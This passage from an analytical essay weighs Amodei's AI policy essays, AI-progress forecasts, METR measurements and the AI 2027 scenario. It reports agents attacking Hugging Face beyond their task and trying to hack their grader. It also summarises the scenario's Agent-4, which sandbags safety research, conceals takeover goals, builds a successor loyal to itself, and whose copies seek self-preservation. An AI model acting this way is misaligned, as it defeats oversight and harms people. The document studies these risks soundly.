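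Amodei uses this similarity to answer people who would rely on good AI systems to restrain bad ones. Companies train their models by similar methods, perhaps even from a few shared base models, so their safeguards could fail together. This argument is strong if the only checks on a model are copies of it, but weaker if they also include ordinary software, human inspectors and the ability to shut systems down.

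A population of AI copies has advantages that no country has. A country needs decades to raise a virologist, but the owner of one excellent virologist model can run as many copies as the chips allow. The owner can also retrain them all, inspect their internal workings or go back to last month's version. But a thief can steal the entire population by copying one file, which contains the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

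The word "country" also suggests a common purpose, which the copies may not have. They could work for thousands of different customers, all obey one owner, or share an aim that came from faulty training and that no owner wanted. The adviser needs to know which of these she faces, and she can't infer it from the number of geniuses.

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence on whether copies of an AI would act together. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. So copies can combine for a purpose that nobody gave them. But METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200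 agents joined in. The other 500 or so may have lacked the opportunity, so this doesn't prove that they dissented, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a million copies will act as one.

### The same country at work on medicine

The 2024 essay describes the same geniuses curing diseases. Amodei rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world instantly and the view that it would add very little. He expects a "messy admixture" of the two that varies from task to task. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more field or worker, and Amodei wants to ask the same about intelligence, such as how much more a laboratory would discover if its staff were cleverer, and what else limits it.

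Amodei names several limits on how fast intelligence can produce results. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In some fields the necessary data do not exist yet. Physical equipment takes time to build. People also slow things down through clinical trials, laws and habit. An intelligent system can get around some of these limits, for example by inventing a faster experiment, but doing so takes years.

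For biology, he predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual speed. The system he imagines would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people in the laboratory. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make many of the major discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. But famous scientists also get better laboratories, bigger grants and the best students, so part of their success may come from advantages that intelligence alone would not supply.

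Amodei is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both require an average of at least 100 years of progress per year, but the one-year case leaves much less time for delays at the start. A ten-year programme can spend its first years building instruments and then use them, whereas a one-year programme would end before its first long trial finished.

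In this essay, Amodei expects millions of geniuses, each thinking at least ten times as fast as a person, to speed up progress in biology only tenfold. He therefore assumes that experiments and institutions keep most of the extra thinking from speeding it up further. In January 2026 he gives those limits much less weight. Some of the difference is justified, because attackers don't have to wait for regulators as drug companies do, and an attack on computers doesn't require cell cultures. But drone factories and new weapons need materials, tests and construction, just as medicines do. If these limits hold biology to ten times its usual speed, they should also slow a military takeover that depends on new hardware.

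Amodei also changed his mind about how much powerful AI would help build still more powerful AI. In 2024 he expected the effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, because extra intelligence would bring diminishing returns in AI development, as it would elsewhere. By September 2026 this feedback loop was his first reason for slowing down.

### Capability, adoption and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the inference that a clever system would be a powerful one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world through people and institutions. They argue that AI methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds. If a company trains a model this year that can design a drug, someone still has to turn it into a tool that chemists can use, and hospitals and regulators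 have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They consider "superintelligent" AI, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. On their view, the adviser has skipped several steps, because even if the country's weapons designers come up with a brilliant missile, an armed force still has to test it, buy it and learn to use it.

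Amodei replies to the economic part of this objection in his essay. He agrees that large companies adopt technology slowly, which is why he allows up to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs even though he expects powerful AI sooner. But he argues that new companies can build themselves around AI and displace the slow ones, and that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. So he thinks slow adoption only delays the effects. The disagreement is about how long the delay will last, and five years would call for very different preparations than thirty.

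Slow adoption protects less well against attacks. A hospital that has not adopted AI can still be the victim of an AI-run cyberattack, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that attacked it. This supports Amodei on security more than on economics. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider misuse and accidents, and they propose resilience, meaning a society that can absorb such shocks and recover. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that existing institutions coped, while Amodei fears what a more capable group of agents would do.

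Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations overlap with Amodei's more than their views of AI do. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI, which is also the purpose of the transparency laws Amodei supports. They disagree with him about drastic measures, warning that those designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

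### From the essay to a bill

Amodei went beyond transparency in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He now imagines the country of geniuses with 100 million people, assigning 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and science, and leaving the rest unassigned. He writes that a nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

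His argument for regulation, however, relies mainly on a model that already existed, Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that AI posed a serious risk to computer security. He therefore proposed to regulate the most powerful models like aircraft. Independent testers would check them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He limited the proposal to dangers that were emerging at the time and said stricter rules might be necessary later.

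The June essay also proposes wage insurance, which would pay people the difference between their old and new salaries when they have to take a lower-paid job. Under other proposals in the essay, drug regulators would prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials, so that approval doesn't take seven or eight years when new drugs arrive in large numbers. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as good as the government's. Democracies would form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

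In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", but in September he wrote that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that a more capable group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now would be valuable.

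His plan had three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic countries would agree on standards and limits. Third, those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down.

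Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes a law with five principles. The most unusual would limit how quickly AI can build its own successor. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety measures, though he suggests no values for the thresholds. Anthropic took a small step towards slowing by postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period.

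The effect of such a wait depends on how fast the loop runs. If each generation of models takes six months to develop and the wait can't overlap with other work, 60 to 90 days makes a generation a third to a half longer. If AI researchers cut a generation to one month, the same wait makes it three or four times as long. The rule therefore has relatively little effect while progress is slow and restrains it most when people have the least time to check each model. That makes it sensible when estimates of the loop's strength are as rough as those of Cunningham and colleagues.

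Critics mostly question who would enforce these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. That is a reason to discount claims that only Anthropic can check, but not to oppose binding tests, which would apply to Anthropic as well. Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

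In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that the tests and reports would have consequences, since an unwilling company could satisfy the law while telling regulators little in its report. He adds that the evaluators already inside the companies don't have the full access that employees have. He also finds that Amodei's essay gives no argument for his belief that companies can build such AI safely, though the whole case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on it.

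### Proposals with and without the country

| Proposal | What has to be true for it to make sense |
|---|---|
| Tests for hacking and biological risks | Existing models, or slightly better ones, can help cause serious harm |
| Screening of gene-synthesis orders | Someone might order a dangerous pathogen, with or without AI |
| Limits on government purchases of bulk personal data | AI can already analyse such data on a large scale |
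| Wage insurance | AI displaces some workers |
| Long-term income support for much of the workforce | AI permanently reduces the demand for human labour |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model to build the next | AI speeds up AI research faster than people can check the results |
| A democratic coalition that denies chips to adversaries | A lead in AI brings a large military or political advantage |

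The first four make sense without a country of geniuses. Someone who fully accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view could support them as ordinary regulation. The case for the waiting period depends on a fast feedback loop in AI research, but not on 50 million geniuses or a system that surpasses a Nobel laureate in biology. The case for long-term income support depends on systems that are close to Amodei's definition and also cheap, which the definition does not specify.

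The coalition depends most on the thought experiment. A more limited case for chip controls is that they make it harder for a repressive government to run today's surveillance systems. But Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which is apt only if a lead in models quickly becomes a lead in weapons. If armies adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of most institutions, a three-year lead in models might give a much smaller military advantage.

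Chip controls may also make the third step of his September plan harder, since the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold back its AI industry. Mowshowitz supports the controls but thinks such openly adversarial language is unlikely to help. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), a commentary on the plan, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, and President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins".

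## Testing the prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic gave a date for Amodei's country of geniuses in its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on a national plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) wrote there that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a public post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed the date to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay, Amodei wrote only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

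"We expect powerful AI by early 2027" is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, unlike a statement that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. People can check the prediction only if they agree on what counts as powerful AI and when early 2027 ends. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to settle both points in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025).

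### Three tests and a deadline

Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to do all of the following:

- Carry out all or nearly all AI R&D, so that AI progress continues without human help about as fast as it does with human researchers, or faster.
- Take over nearly all the R&D that people could do remotely at any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields, once it has the necessary background.
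- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The AI doesn't have to do all of this work at once, because there may not be enough chips. Greenblatt guesses there would be enough to automate more than a quarter of remote white-collar work in the United States.

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these things at the start of July 2027. This is a generous interpretation of "early 2027" as the first half of the year. AI R&D should be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. An AI might need time to learn the background of other jobs, and a company could keep its best system secret, but he still expects good public evidence fairly soon.

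The rule does not settle what to conclude if, in July 2027, an AI can run AI research by itself but is still bad at chemistry and tax audits. The prediction would not have clearly failed, but it would be hard to claim that a country of geniuses had arrived. This could well happen, since Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in narrow skills such as programming.

Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. He assumed about 50%, while his own estimate was about 6%. If the prediction fails, the result will favour his estimate by less than two to one, because he gave failure about a 94% chance and assumed Anthropic gave it about 50%. If the prediction comes true, the result will favour Anthropic's by more than eight to one. A failure would therefore be only weak evidence about who forecasts better, which is one reason to look for earlier signs.

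### Checkpoints on the way to March 2027

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thinks this did not come true and would be a poor measure anyway. By late 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its projects, but they reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

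So he wrote a timeline that he thought Anthropic should expect if its prediction was right. Task length in the table is the time a competent engineer with no special knowledge of the project would need.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About half of engineering tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
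| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks, and nearly all that take a day or two |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Engineers no longer needed | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Engineers no longer needed | All or nearly all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | Engineers no longer needed | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

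Greenblatt scaled these dates from AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and a system like powerful AI exists by September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had got about as far as the scenario had in June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario remaining. To finish by March 2027, the real world would have to make the same progress in 17 months, so he shortened each interval to about 60% of its length. For example, he shortened the six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI to three and a half. He filled in the earlier steps partly by judgement, assuming that progress would keep speeding up.

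The checkpoints are therefore his reconstruction, and Anthropic never agreed to them. They also assume fairly smooth progress. If AI misses one, the prediction could still come true, but only through a large, sudden breakthrough.

### Why only 6%

If "many months" means about four, the timeline requires task length to double roughly once a month between March and September 2026. Greenblatt expected it to double about every six months.

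He based this on METR's time horizons. If the trend continued, models at the end of 2026 would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. He guessed that a model's time horizon on an AI company's own engineering work was about half its METR figure. He therefore expected that in December 2026 AI would complete tasks that take nearly a day and make engineers about 1.75 times as fast, which roughly matches the table's entry for March.

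AI might push progress above the trend by speeding up its own development. Greenblatt replied that even if engineers became ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could also push progress above the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened roughly once a decade. He thought that even after AI could do all the engineering, it might take another one to four years to reach powerful AI.

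He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. AI had hardly been able to work on software independently 18 months earlier, so there was little history to extrapolate from. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

### Task lengths ran ahead of the trend

In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%. Greenblatt had projected these values for the end of the year. Anthropic had been using the model internally since 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt's rule is to halve the time horizon, and half of 16 hours is one working day, his checkpoint for March 2026. By this measure, progress was still on track for powerful AI in March 2027, and his own forecast was about nine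 months too slow.

The same comparison doesn't work for June. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, which corresponds to a METR figure of 160 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR gets its figures by fitting a curve that relates the human time for each task to the model's chance of success, so they depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

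*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time hardly changes, but if the human times are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon moves up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour reading could then mean anything from 7 to 37 hours. Such readings are precise enough for extending a trend, but not for showing whether a model passed a one-day checkpoint.

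Equal multiples on METR's time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

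The kind of task makes an even larger difference. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in 2026, Greenblatt estimates that the best public models in March had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software projects that need no new ideas and whose results a computer can check easily. An AI can write its own tests for such a project and keep correcting the program until it passes, so it can recover from most of its mistakes. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long.

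His own trials show how uneven this is. On two very large software projects, his AI system did what he judged to be three to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research problem that people had already optimized heavily, it made a few days to just over a week of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

This also undermines one of his checkpoints. He had written that AI would rebuild something like the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in October or November 2026, shortly before it automated all research engineering. By early 2026, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. That feat is similar, though it falls short of his full standard, and the automation of engineering did not follow within weeks. Compilers are easier to test than much of an AI company's work.

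In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which assessed public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

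In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. The tasks that AI completes in the company data are much shorter than those in the forecasts. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend implies. The company data are more relevant to Greenblatt's checkpoints than METR's tests are, because the checkpoints concern work inside AI companies. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which made the prediction but has not released comparable figures.

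### How much faster the companies work

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own measures of AI R&D automation in September 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is based on how much of its AI research and engineering Claude "leads", meaning Claude takes the main role while people supervise. The company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in Claude's judgement could affect the result.

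OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Neither measure answers the question in Greenblatt's table, which is how much faster engineers work. Anthropic's staff have answered it several times:

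| Time | Greenblatt's checkpoint | What Anthropic's staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.25 times |
| Spring 2026 | 1.8 times | 4 times |
| Summer 2026 | Almost 3 times | About 6 times |
| Autumn 2026 | About 5 times | About 12 times |

The first two staff figures come from the AI Futures Project, and the last two from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They are poor evidence that Anthropic was well ahead of the timeline, because Anthropic chose heavy users of its coding tool for the 2025 survey, and the latest figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Outsiders give much lower numbers. For the second quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, and Greenblatt privately put the gain for all AI R&D labour at 1.7 times. A METR study of software developers found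 a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The forecast depends heavily on which estimate of the speed-up is used. In a simple model from the AI Futures Project, the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo assumes that his "automated coder" arrives when the speed-up reaches about 20. Getting there takes about 21 months from a speed-up of 2 if the gain doubles every five months, but less than three months from the staff's figure of 12 in October 2026 if it doubles every three and a half months.

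### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the overall pace of AI progress at Anthropic instead of individual productivity. Between August and October 2026, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI.

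On those figures, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is compatible with a twelvefold gain for individuals, given Greenblatt's estimate that engineers working ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. But it doesn't confirm that gain, and METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence.

Anthropic had said in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it found no sustained doubling of AI progress attributable to AI. A factor of 1.7 is barely consistent with that finding, and the top of METR's interval is above 2. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that estimates of the total speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in that card to about 1.7 in the later one for Claude Haiku 5.5, and then to METR's 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

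METR's result has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

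Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration, and people who have studied them disagree about whether the company has passed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

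### What the evidence settles so far

Anthropic had not met the AI R&D test in October 2026. METR learned that research there advanced mainly because people used AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's finding, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This is far short of the December checkpoint, at which research engineering needs no people. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. The prediction looks likely to fail, but its deadline is July 2027.

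All this evidence is about AI research and programming, so it is a much weaker guide to whether an AI could take over the remote work of a chemistry laboratory or an accounting firm. Poor judgement on open-ended tasks would be a handicap in both.

Greenblatt's forecast has also done badly. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt had said in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the checkpoints, he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. By spring 2026, he had raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. In January, Amodei was already suggesting a timeline of one to two years, or perhaps much longer, which extends past Greenblatt's deadline.

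A deliberate slowdown could make the result harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project now forecasts how AI would progress if companies moved as fast as technically feasible, but Greenblatt's tests include no such condition. Anthropic has decided to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which would move a March 2027 arrival only to mid-April. If companies or governments stopped work for six months, AI could fail all three tests in July even if Anthropic had been right about what was technically possible.

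## The AI researchers of the AI 2027 scenario

Greenblatt scaled his checkpoints from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with a series of imagined AI researchers. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which trains Agent-1, uses it to speed up the research that produces Agent-2, and continues in this way until it has Agent-5 in November 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story forwards from April 2025, asking at each point what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible.

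Amodei's country of geniuses appears overnight, but in AI 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain takes about two years to build something similar. AI 2027 therefore has to specify who knows about each system, who steals it and what the company does with it. It also gives specific numbers, many of which critics have been able to check.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

| System | Date | Ability | Copies and speed | Effect on algorithmic progress |
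|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems, fails at simple long tasks | Not stated | 1.5 times as fast |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as the best research engineers | Thousands of copies | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | 4 times |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 300,000 copies at about 50 times | About 50 times |
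| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best human researchers | 400,000 copies at about 100 times | Not stated |

The last column is the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same computing power. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, so a multiplier of 4 speeds up overall AI progress by only about 2 to 2.5 times.

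Agent-3 does 6 million human-equivalent years of work in a year and Agent-4 does 15 million, two and a half times as much. The multiplier rises more than twelvefold, so most of the increase comes from better judgement. Agent-3 writes superb code but is at first poor at deciding which experiments to run, a skill AI 2027 calls "research taste", so OpenBrain's scientists have to supply it. By June the scientists have little left to add. When they propose an idea, the AIs often reply at once with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

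### The vote on Agent-4

OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of goals and rules. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 develops the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats the rules as an annoying constraint. Because OpenBrain trusts it to design Agent-5, Agent-4 doesn't need to escape. It can secretly build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of following the rules.

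The safety team finds some evidence of this, but no proof. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some AI safety research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, which suggests that they had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity show that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee with members from the company and the administration.

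The story splits when this committee decides whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. The safety researchers want to stop and have the weaker Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to much of the government, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and humanity survives. The race ending was written first. The other was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but AI 2027 doesn't offer it as a recommendation.

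The vote concerns a model that the public can't use, so rules about product releases would not cover it. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only external deployment. Amodei's proposed waiting period covers internal use, so it would apply, but its 60 to 90 days would use up OpenBrain's whole lead. The committee would probably accept it only if DeepCent had to wait too, or if the lead were longer. DeepCent is so close partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February, so better protection of its weights might have changed the vote.

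People also have to catch Agent-4 before they can vote on it, and *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that they would fail to. The scenario also assumes that hundreds of thousands of copies act as one. It argues that copies of a model are much more alike than any company's employees, and that the group would try to preserve itself even if no single copy minded being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports this, since many of the agents did not join in.

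### The superhuman coder and its successors

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that does the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The tasks include building and running experiments but not deciding which ones are worthwhile.

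*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) adds three later milestones. It estimates how long people working without AI, and with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from each milestone to the next.

| Milestone | What it can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job, 30 times faster | 5 | 4 years |
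| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's job, 30 times faster | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | |

The four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. "Far better" means that the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher is twice the gap between a typical researcher at the company and its best one, measured in doublings of the value of their work.

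The three intervals add up to 118 years of human research, which the scenario fits into nine months of 2027. If the multiplier rises at a steady percentage rate as the work gets done, the first four years of work take about five months, the next 19 years take less than four months, and the last 95 years take two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives about a year in total, with very wide margins of error. They think the 95 years could be anything from 2.4 to a million, and they give at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive until after 2100, even with a superhuman coder in March 2027.

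Their multipliers are guesses too. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes the coding itself about 100 times as fast, but research still has to wait for experiments to run and for people to discuss the results. They then estimate how much the company could gain by using its chips better:

- It could give most of its chips to the most important project at any moment, because new code would always be ready to run (1.5 to 3 times).
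- It could use smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs early and stop failed experiments at once (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- It would lose a little because copies share blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Multiplied together, these give about 5.8, which they lower to 5. The scenario itself uses 4.

The same method gives 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this as too high and use two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24, to get 25. The estimate of 26 starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast. They have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, which by a rough estimate cuts their progress per hour to 22%, so they make about 7 times as much progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the company's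 best researcher, then roughly halve it for shared blind spots.

The evidence for these steps is thin. The 22% comes from two informal polls, one with six respondents, and the authors adjusted the result by judgement. The 2.5 comes from eight acquaintances who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It is also troubling that the authors get the multiplier for the superhuman coder from a method they reject for the superhuman researcher, as they acknowledge.

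### The bottleneck objection

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the total gain from speeding up part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If 90% of the work runs 30 times faster and the rest does not speed up, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.03), or about 7.7. Even if the 90% took no time, the whole job would run only ten times faster. For an overall speed-up of 25, less than 4% of the work can remain at its old pace. For a speed-up of 2,000, the limit is less than 0.05%, which is under one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours.

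*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the scenario, objects that AI research involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In the comments under the essay, its author imagines 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

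Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagine that running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and that an AI can't speed this up but is brilliant at choosing which experiments to run. If it makes the same discovery with ten experiments instead of a hundred, the slow half of the work shrinks too, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. The essay accepts that better choices help, but replies that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably learn late, and that it can't make up for every other bottleneck.

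Greenblatt's simpler answer was that, on his reading of the definitions, an AI reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant skill does. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at whatever task would otherwise limit it, and he thinks it would probably be competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The essay had taken the term to mean an AI that was superhuman only at what people with the job title "AI researcher" do.

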